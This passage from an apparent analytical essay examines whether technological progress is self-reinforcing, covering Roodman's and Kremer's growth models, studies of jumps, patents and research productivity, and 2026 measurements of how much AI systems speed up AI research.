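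In Roodman's model, the exponent B sets how strongly growth depends on output, with zero meaning no dependence. His preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BC, puts B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the output-dependent part of the growth rate by 46 per cent. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories, so a single rule with random shocks can produce both the agricultural and the industrial revolutions. This match is a weaker test of the model than it may seem, because Roodman fitted the model to the same history.

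In the model's median projection from 2019, output becomes infinite in 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Other choices of data give median dates from 2041 to 2060. Under the model, the chance that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

That near-certainty depends on the model being right, and recent growth has been slower than the model implies. Ignoring chance, an explosion in 2047 with B at 0.55 implies that the economy was growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. World output had doubled since 2000, growing by an average of 3.7 per cent a year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

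The result also depends on the starting date. When Roodman began in one million BC, the probability that humanity would never take off was 97.8 per cent under the fitted model, but when he began in 10,000 BC, a takeoff was practically certain. He prefers the later start because the development of language may have changed how technology accumulates, but in giving that reason he concedes that one rule does not cover the whole record.

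Roodman also tested whether errors in the early data could have produced the result. When he lowered all the figures, cutting older ones more, the median date moved to 2050. When he raised them in the same way, it moved to 2043. This shows that a consistent bias would make little difference, but it does not address Garfinkel's concern that separate errors in individual figures can create or hide a jump.

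Roodman's theoretical argument is more persuasive than his dates. Standard growth models produce steady growth because something in them, usually population or technology, is set to grow at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. When Roodman let output feed every input, including people, the economy almost always exploded or declined. In one pair of simulations, technology, capital and skills all started at 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy stayed almost flat for a long time and exploded around 1800, while the second shrank.

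This holds even when ideas get much harder to find. In Roodman's example, the economy could settle at a constant level only if every doubling of technology cut the return on research spending to 1/512 of what it had been. American data since 1930 suggest a cut to about an eighth. He concludes that the steady growth of the last two centuries is the puzzle, and that it could be a temporary departure from the longer trend. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could grow far faster or collapse, though he does not expect infinite output.

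### Falling birth rates and machine labour

Roodman's simulated economies explode because more output always produces more people or more of something that can replace them. In the real world, that link has weakened as families have become smaller, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Kremer explains how growth could have caused this transition.

Populations can grow only so fast, and world population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year. If land accounts for a third of production, growth at that rate is enough to absorb an improvement in technology of only 0.67 per cent a year. When technology improves faster than that, income per person rises. As people get richer, they at first have more surviving children, then fewer. Kremer lists several possible reasons for the decline, including the higher value of parents' time, especially women's, and the cost of educating children.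 In his model, the loop therefore speeds up until prosperity, rather than famine, slows population growth, which is roughly what happened.

The transition leaves growth dependent on how fast the number of researchers rises. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. Even in the United Nations' high projection, world population growth falls from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent by 2100. Better education can offset some of this slowdown. Sandberg reports the systems theorist Francis Heylighen's view that parents have switched from having many children to investing more in each, so that progress depends more on technology and less on numbers. That could keep the loop going for a while, but people can't spend an ever larger share of their lives at school.

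Machines that do research could restore the link between output and the number of researchers, because higher output could pay for more of them regardless of birth rates. The absence of any acceleration since 1880 doesn't count against this. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that models with diminishing returns to research, like Jones's, are consistent both with that absence and with super-exponential growth wherever more output leads to more people. The restored feedback could also be much faster than the old one, and Sandberg thinks extremely rapid growth would be likely if minds could be copied.

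Kremer combined the long-run record with modern growth rates to make rough estimates of how research output depends on population and technology. He found that it rises with the number of people to the power 1.2 and with the level of technology to the power 0.4. With a fixed number of researchers, only the 0.4 applies. That is below the threshold of 1 in the general growth equation, so the growth rate declines. If the number of machine researchers rose in proportion to technology, the exponents would add up to 1.6, and growth would accelerate.

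The weak point is the 1.2, which Kremer estimated for human beings. His model assumes that each person has an independent chance of a new idea. That may be nearly true of people, whose lives and problems differ, but a thousand copies of one program may all have the same idea.

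## Records of invention: jumps, patents and research effort

World totals can hide a sudden advance in one technology because they combine it with everything else people make. Records of individual technologies, patents and research spending are more detailed, and some of them show how one invention leads to another. Researchers looking for discontinuities in these records mostly look for jumps above trend.

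### How large is a jump?

Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance, but only when cold enough. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the figures for the 140-year jump of 1987, when a new ceramic raised the record from 35 kelvin to 93 in one year. At the old rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years, 140 more than it did.

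AI Impacts (2019) subtracts the elapsed time, so a record that stands still for a century and then catches up doesn't count as a jump. A jump is "large" if it amounts to at least 100 years of progress, and "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. The robustness test matters because in a short or noisy series almost any new point will miss the trend line.

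*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported that ten events had caused large, robust jumps. The post gives the number of trends examined as 37 at the start but 38 in its summary, and the project's main page also gives 38. Both pages imply a total of 63 events, including five that caused smaller robust jumps and 48 whose departures from trend were less clear. One event can cause jumps in several trends, so the main page counts 88 jumps, of which 14 were both large and robust.

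### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts' main page reports at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent). This share is a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for them and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. Even in these trends, large, robust jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of total progress on average.

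The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, or 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of these 12 would pass the stricter test of being large and robust, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

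Sempere's count covers more technologies but involves less measurement, because he relied mainly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement. He warned that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many. Some of his headings, such as aviation, also contain many separate technologies, so they are more likely to include at least one jump. The true rate of large, clear jumps is probably well below a third, but they are not extremely rare.

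Park and Magee (2016) were more sceptical in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*. They argued that no known result demonstrated a statistically reliable jump in performance, since missing data in a fast-improving field can make steady progress look abrupt. AI Impacts measures two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, as jumps of over a thousand years of progress each at the previous rate, but concedes that gaps in the record could explain both. Missing records could not explain the jump to nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, while early nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

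What people measure also affects how many jumps they find. Product features, such as ship size, had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. None of the three measures closest to overall value, such as the real price of books, had a clear jump. A loop from one technology to the next depends more on usefulness than on size, so a count dominated by features probably overstates how often a jump could start such a loop.

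### Did the jumps speed up later progress?

A jump is evidence of self-reinforcement only if progress is faster afterwards for reasons connected with the jump. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump, but she called this a quick observation that needed checking. Individual cases are mixed.

| Event | Record | What happened next |
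|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Taller pyramids for about a century, then nothing taller for almost 4,000 years |
| The *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Largest ship | Apparently no larger ship for forty years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | The cable worked for about a month, and the next one came eight years later |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | A rise from 106 knots to 288 by 1945 |
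| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | A rise from 93 kelvin to about 125 by 1988, and above 130 by 1993 |

The pyramids, the ship and the first cable had no lasting effect on the pace. Records for crossing the Atlantic did rise faster after the 1919 flight, but the flight didn't cause this. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903 but lacked the range to cross. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest liners were averaging by 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been six years ahead of the ships. By the time a bomber had the range, aeroplanes were so much faster than ships that the jump was 351 years. The record had switched from the slow trend of ships to the fast trend of aeroplanes, without either trend having to accelerate. The same thing happens in Hanson's growth modes when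 a fast-growing sector overtakes an old economy.

The first intercontinental missile was almost bound to make an even larger jump in the speed record. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest. Grace notes that someone following rocket development could have predicted the jump.

Superconductors are the best candidate for feedback, because the first ceramic one, in 1986, led researchers to try similar materials. AI Impacts puts the new rate of progress at 5.7 kelvin a year, but that appears to be an average starting from the 1986 record, so it includes the 58-kelvin jump itself. If the average runs to 2015, where the data end, the rise without the jump is nearly 4 kelvin a year, still about nine times the old rate. Much of that rise came in the first year, with a gain of about 32 kelvin between 1987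 and 1988. The record then took five years to pass 130 kelvin. One discovery clearly helped to produce others, but the effect soon weakened.

Jumps and faster progress can also appear together because the first record of a faster period already lies above the old trend, and may lie far above it if records are rare. Grace interprets the Pyramid of Djoser this way, as the start of a new rate of growth. If jumps generally led to more jumps, they should have become more frequent. Most of the jumps date from after 1800, when historical records are better, but seven of the nine robust ones since 1900 had happened by 1960.

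### Electric motors and factory buildings

A cluster of inventions can arrive quickly and still take decades to affect productivity. The economic historian Paul David made this point about electric power in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to supply half.

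A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Without shafts, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and one machine could stop without stopping the others. But few owners would demolish a sound building to get these benefits, so the change came only as old factories wore out or demand justified new ones. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s.

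The motors, buildings and layouts pass the parts test, because together they had a much larger effect than fitting a motor to an old factory. They also show that a loop can have a long generation time when it runs through buildings. There was no visible break in productivity in the 1880s, even though the key invention was already on sale. The later surge may not have been self-reinforcing. Once factories had converted, productivity stayed at its higher level, but conversion no longer added to growth. Assembly lines spread over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the surge was due to motors.

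### Which technologies go into a patent?

Patents are one way to test whether inventors mostly combine existing technologies. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) uses the codes that examiners assigned to American patents from 1790 to 2010. Each of the about 161,000 codes describes a narrow capability, and the codes are grouped into 474 classes. A patent with two or more codes counts as a combination.

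Suppose five patents have the codes A, A+B, A+B, C+D+E and E. They contain five different codes and four different sets of codes, since A+B appears twice. In the real records, 77 per cent of patents combine at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code, but that share has since fallen to about 12 per cent.

Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew exponentially together. After that, new codes became much rarer, while new combinations kept pace with patents. Throughout the two centuries, about 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used. Inventors were far from running out of new combinations, because 161,000 codes can form 13 billion pairs, as well as larger groups.

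This pattern supports Weitzman's account of invention more than the simplest TAP equation. The number of possible combinations grew far faster than the number that inventors tried, so something other than a shortage of possibilities must have limited the rate of invention. Inventors also didn't choose at random, since 40 per cent of patents repeat a combination and random choices would almost never do so. Older codes were not noticeably more likely to be reused, so early technologies did not gain a growing advantage from being established.

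Patent numbers can also overstate how adventurous invention has become. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes had them all in a single class. That share fell to about 30 per cent after the Second World War, as inventors combined more distant technologies, but it has risen to about half again since 1970. Patenting boomed over the same period, and more than half of all American patents date from 1980 or later.

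The codes do not show whether inventions become ingredients of later ones, which self-reinforcement requires. They describe only what is new about an invention, so a patent for a better pump need not mention steel. An invention also can't enter the stock of codes unless examiners create a code for it. The slowdown in new codes may also be partly due to record-keeping. Examiners reclassify old patents whenever they add a code, so a code created in 1990 that fits a patent from 1850 will seem to date from 1850.

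Citations record descent more directly. Park and Magee used them to look for patents that join separate lines of work and leave a lasting mark on a field. Their best measure was

score = P × m ÷ (1 + b + m)

Here m is the number of main lines of work that meet in the patent, and b is the number of earlier patents in the field that it cites. P, or persistence, estimates how much of the patent's knowledge survives in later patents. A patent that joins three lines, cites four predecessors and has a persistence of 0.8 scores 0.8 × 3/8 = 0.3. Dividing by b stops a patent from scoring highly just because it cites many others.

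When Park and Magee planted one such patent in simulated networks, the score ranked it among the top three patents 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The score also identified three patents behind a breakthrough sensor for reading magnetic disks. The simulation is a weak test, because the planted patent was designed to join two lines and persist, the properties that raise the score. The disk sensor is better evidence, but it is only one case. A high score doesn't require faster progress afterwards, so a patent can be a discontinuity in this sense without any jump in performance.

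### A growing core of linked fields

Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2017), in *Technology networks*, searched for loops between whole fields of technology. They used patents from 1980 to 2011, divided into 121 fields and more than 3,000 regions in 39 countries, and built a network for each year:

1. They recorded which fields each region specialised in, meaning that the field had a larger share of the region's patents than of the world's.
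2. They measured how often regions that specialised in one field specialised in another the year after.
3. They compared each result with 1,000 random networks that kept, on average, the number of specialities in each region and the number of regions in each field.
4. Where the real link was too strong to be likely by chance, they drew an arrow from the earlier field to the later one.

They then looked for an autocatalytic set, which they defined as a group of fields that each receive an arrow from within the group. This is looser than the chemical definition, since it doesn't require each field to have all the inputs it needs. Fields on a loop form the core of the set, and fields that only receive arrows from the core form its periphery.

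In the early 1980s the set consisted almost entirely of chemistry and metallurgy and accounted for about 10 per cent of patents. By the end of the period it contained about half of the fields and almost 80 per cent of patents. At the start, the average field in the set had twice as many patents as the average field outside it, and by 2011 it had ten times as many. The most important fields also changed from chemistry to electricity.

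Napolitano and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fields in the core reinforce one another. In their simplest model, activity in a field rises in proportion to activity in the fields that feed it. Growth is then exponential if the fields form a loop and only polynomial if they form a chain without one. The exponential rate depends on how densely the core is connected. The core became more densely connected over the period, so in the model its growth rate would rise. However, an arrow is either present or absent, and nobody measured how much one field helps another.

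The arrows show only that one speciality came before another, and regions rarely change their specialities from one year to the next. Suppose strong universities in some regions support both chip-making and software. Those regions would specialise in both fields year after year, so one year's chip-making would come before the next year's software, and vice versa. With enough of these regions, the method could draw arrows both ways and find a loop, even if neither field had helped the other. The random networks allow for common fields and diversified regions, but they can't rule out a shared cause.

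Some of the core's growth may also come from the data, because there were far fewer patents in 1980 and real links are harder to detect in sparse records. For the same reason, fields with many patents may be more likely to join the set, rather than gaining patents because they belong to it. A more convincing test would be to find regions that gained one field for an unrelated reason, such as the arrival of a government laboratory, and check which other fields grew there afterwards.

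### How much research each advance takes

Counts of inventions leave out the work that went into them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, included it by splitting growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If growth is steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of their paper, puts the fall in research productivity at 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it about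 every ten years.

At that rate, each doubling of chip density needed about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers had never risen, each doubling would have taken about 15 per cent longer than the last. The table compares the two cases, assuming that twice as many researchers do twice as much.

| Over 42 years | Researchers increase as needed | Researchers stay at the early 1970s number |
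|---|---|---|
| Doublings | 21 | About 10 |
| Length of the last doubling | 2 years | About 7 years |
| Total increase in density | 2 million times | About 1,000 times |

This comes close to the decisive test of self-reinforcement, which holds human labour fixed. Engineers used computers to design chips for much of this period, so better chips helped to produce better chips, but not enough to keep up the pace without many more people. These figures imply an exponent r of about 0.8 in the power law for growth, and the growth rate rises only if r is above 1.

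The shortfall is small enough that automation could change the result. To keep growth steady with the same number of people, each doubling of density would have had to supply 15 per cent more research work. If each doubling had also doubled the amount of research work, the growth rate would have risen by about 74 per cent each time. So falling research productivity, which Thorstad uses as an argument against an intelligence explosion, doesn't rule one out. But density doesn't measure research ability, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip has never doubled the amount of research it does.

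Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether steady exponential growth is the right standard for judging ideas. It argues that because chips were 32 million times as dense after 25 doublings, it is not surprising that the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers (its figure) as the first. By that reckoning, each researcher on the later doubling added over a million times as much density as one on the first. Whether ideas are getting harder to find therefore depends on whether an "idea" means a fixed percentage improvement or a fixed absolute one. The objection is reasonable as a point about definitions, but it does not support the case for acceleration, which requires the percentage growth rate itself to rise.

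According to the blog Nintil, the method works out what progress costs, using measures such as spending on research and development. A laboratory's new computers can therefore count as extra effort, so the rise in effort is not purely a rise in the number of people. Nintil also cites a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, who applied the method outside the United States and found the problem there too.

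### Are inventions becoming less disruptive?

Rising research effort might bring smaller advances as well as costlier ones. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that both papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. They used the CD index, which asks whether later work cites an invention alone or together with the work it was built on. For citations in the first five years,

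CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

- F is the number of later patents that cite the invention but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the invention and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the invention.

If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 4, the index is 4/12, or 0.33. The index ranges from −1, for work that only consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that completely displaces it. If an entry has no recorded references, B and R are both 0, so it scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it.

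In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued that such entries caused the decline. A fault in the plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents, all with a score of 1, from the published histograms, although they were still in the analysis. Removing them almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents. Holst and colleagues then checked 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

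Better record-keeping alone could therefore lower the average. Suppose ordinary papers always score 0.05 and entries with missing references score 1. If the share of entries with missing references falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the average drops from 0.145 to 0.069, even though the papers themselves have not changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains when these entries are removed. They also objected that, by their count, a fifth of the data behind the criticism was not research. It included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which have no references to record. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, 48 were also in the database that Park and colleagues used for papers, and that database correctly recorded the references of 45 of them.

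For patents, both sides find some decline after correcting for missing references, but they disagree about its size. Park and colleagues estimate a fall of 0.155 between 1980 and 2010, slightly more than the gap between an average patent and a group of 37 landmark ones. The two sides also still disagree about papers, partly because they describe the change differently. A shift of 0.082 is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but because most papers score close to zero, it is enough to move a middling paper to the 93rd percentile. With millions of entries, even a tiny change is statistically significant, so significance does little to resolve the disagreement.

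Newer work mostly supports a decline in disruptiveness. Park and colleagues count nearly 100 studies that find one, including some that don't use citations. They also cite Yu and colleagues' analysis of 114 million papers, which allows for missing references. But they cite other studies that found disruptiveness rising in young or fast-changing fields, such as AI and fetal surgery.

Even if patents were certainly becoming less disruptive, that would not show that technology is slowing down. A patent's disruptiveness score falls when later inventors cite it together with its predecessors, as they would be expected to do if they were building on the whole line of work. A technology could therefore become steadily more cumulative, and even improve faster, while its patents became less disruptive.

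## Measurements of AI systems that help to build AI

Patent records show which inventions came before others, but not how much one invention sped up the next. AI research leaves a much fuller record because the researchers and their AI systems both work on computers. A developer can log the code a system writes, the experiments it runs and how often people have to step in. Developers can also use each new system to help build the next, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Here, a discontinuity means a change of growth regime, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds people or chips.

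### The links in the loop

Better AI depends on several inputs, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the public figures for each.

| Input | Its part in the loop | Public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Get more ability out of the same training | Matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 1/700 of the training time by 2026 |
| Chips | Train AI systems and run them | Total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year |
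| Experiments | Show which ideas work | About 90% of the research computing at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2024 |
| Data | Gives systems something to learn from | Almost nothing on what developers spend |
| Money | Pays for all the rest | AI firms' revenue grows about threefold a year, but investors fund much of the spending |
| Human judgement | Chooses questions and interprets results | Staff numbers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, which doesn't measure judgement |

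The most important gap in the data is how much developers spend on running AI systems for their own research. Outsiders have almost no figures on this, so they cannot tell how much of the research effort those systems already supply.

### The calibration step by step

Feedback loops sustain acceleration only if their strengths add up to more than 1. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues quantified this rule for AI. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

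Their condition is a product of three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

1. **Return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and chips, so the ratio is about 1. Each doubling of efficiency then requires a doubling of research effort if the pace is to hold.
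2. **Points from better algorithms.** Models trained with twice the computing power score about 4.5 points higher. An algorithm that is twice as efficient gets twice as much out of the same chips, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that it also adds 4.5 points. In the formula this becomes 6.5 points for each factor of 2.7.
3. **The threshold.** The condition is now 1 × (effort per point) × 6.5 > 1, so each point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort.
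4. **The actual figure.** Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point.

At 9 per cent, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by just under half, but effort would have to double to maintain the pace of progress. Although AI would speed up research, progress would still slow down unless developers kept adding people or chips.

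Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration behind that conclusion very rough, and changing one input at a time shows how much the conclusion depends on each.

| Change to the calibration | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% | 9% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
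| Staff supply only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | Over 17% |

The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. A 2026 estimate covering every stage is a tenfold improvement a year, which by itself would reverse the result. Both figures are hard to check because developers have mostly stopped publishing how much computing power they use for training. Research effort may also be growing faster. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of the return to research with a 90 per cent interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Across that range alone, the threshold varies from 7 to 21 per cent.

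The fourfold estimate is probably too high. It is based on people's impressions of their own work, and a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR study found that AI had made experienced programmers less productive. Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research as a whole, because experiments need computing power however productive the staff are.

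The correction in the last row of the table would raise the estimate. The 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, so the latest models may add more than the average. On balance, correcting the most likely errors would lower the estimate. AI is probably still below the threshold, but close enough that a few more generations of models could take it past.

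Researchers can also estimate the gain per point indirectly, by multiplying the improvement in each AI worker by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers. Older work by Epoch AI implies that one index point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a system. AI workers would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach the threshold on the higher figure, and nearly all of it on the lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. This method assumes that developers divide their money in the most productive way, but it does not rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

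Crossing the threshold might rapidly make AI systems better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check each result, without giving them the broader abilities that matter to the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

### What the developers count

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other documents to rate its internal work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

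Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes these figures as the clearest indication yet that AI can help to speed up the development of future models. They are good evidence that the division of labour has changed, but they don't measure speed. If the 26 per cent is a share of researchers' time, and supervising Claude takes them no time, they would finish the same work in 74 per cent of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The share could also rise without any speed-up if agents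 took on extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges further weaknesses in the ratings: there is no standard method for such measurements, and using AI to evaluate work done by AI carries a risk. An error that makes a system's work look more independent than it was could affect both the work and its rating.

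On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that this claim rests on the company's own metrics.

Some of those metrics measure use. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher by usage was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the count, and Li and colleagues caution that such figures do not measure effective research labour.

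OpenAI's success figures are more informative. The agents' success rate on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents produced. An AI system again scored the tasks, and it could score only those with a clear outcome, which probably leaves out much of the most open-ended work.

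### Tests on unpublished research questions

Independent researchers have mostly tested AI on tasks that a computer can score, such as making a small language model train faster. Agents now beat expert humans at some of these tasks. Another approach is to submit AI-written papers for anonymous review at conferences. In 2025, one of three papers from AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. A single acceptance is weak evidence because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

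Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. Those researchers then reviewed what the agents wrote, as they would a conference submission.

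| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both scores meant clear rejection. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those of the original researchers, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They finished with time to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

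The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. Those reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They lacked the judgement to see that a line of research was failing and to start again.

The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and it failed in nearly all the same ways. The faults are therefore unlikely to come from one model or one set of tools. Newer systems may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

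These results do not contradict OpenAI's claim, because a research intern carries out well-defined tasks under direction, while the agents in this test had to define the tasks themselves. A self-reinforcing loop that needs a person to choose each step can't run much faster than people can choose.

Anthropic has some evidence that AI is getting better at deciding what to do next in AI research. In its comparison of such decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. But choosing one good step is easier than directing a six-day project, where early mistakes limit what later steps can achieve.

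### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added to the company's products and tools per day rose about eightfold. By then Claude was writing most of that code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review then became the constraint, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Anthropic described this as a case of Amdahl's law, which also underlies Thorstad's example of a program that engineers can only partly speed up.

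Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 40 writing code, 30 waiting for experiments and 30 reviewing code and deciding what to do next. If writing the code takes 5 days instead of 40, the project takes 65 days and runs about 1.5 times as fast. If the extra code also adds 10 days of reviewing, the project takes 75 days and runs about 1.3 times as fast. Writing the code instantly would save only 5 more days.

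OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since its records began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown greatly, so AI does not account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It does not expect the overall pace of progress to increase as fast as its counts of code and experiments.

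The length of the tasks that AI can complete is another imperfect guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tests can measure. The report also describes a benchmark that gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about a fifth of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is necessary for research, but somebody else has already chosen the question and the method. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and argues that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

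The most useful evidence from inside AI developers would directly measure how a new model affects their work. A developer could randomly assign some teams the new model and others the old one, then compare what they achieve over several months. Cunningham and colleagues ask for this kind of experiment because surveys record only how productive people feel.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

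The number of automated researchers could grow much faster than the supply of chips they need for experiments. If AI supplied ten times as much research labour while the computing power for experiments stayed the same, how much the chip shortage limited progress would depend on whether extra thinking could make up for fewer experiments per researcher.

- If every project needs labour and experiments in a fixed proportion, research effort doesn't rise at all.
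- If labour always accounts for a third of research effort, the effort rises about 2.2 times.
- If labour can fully replace experiments, the effort rises by several times, depending on how much of it came from labour before.

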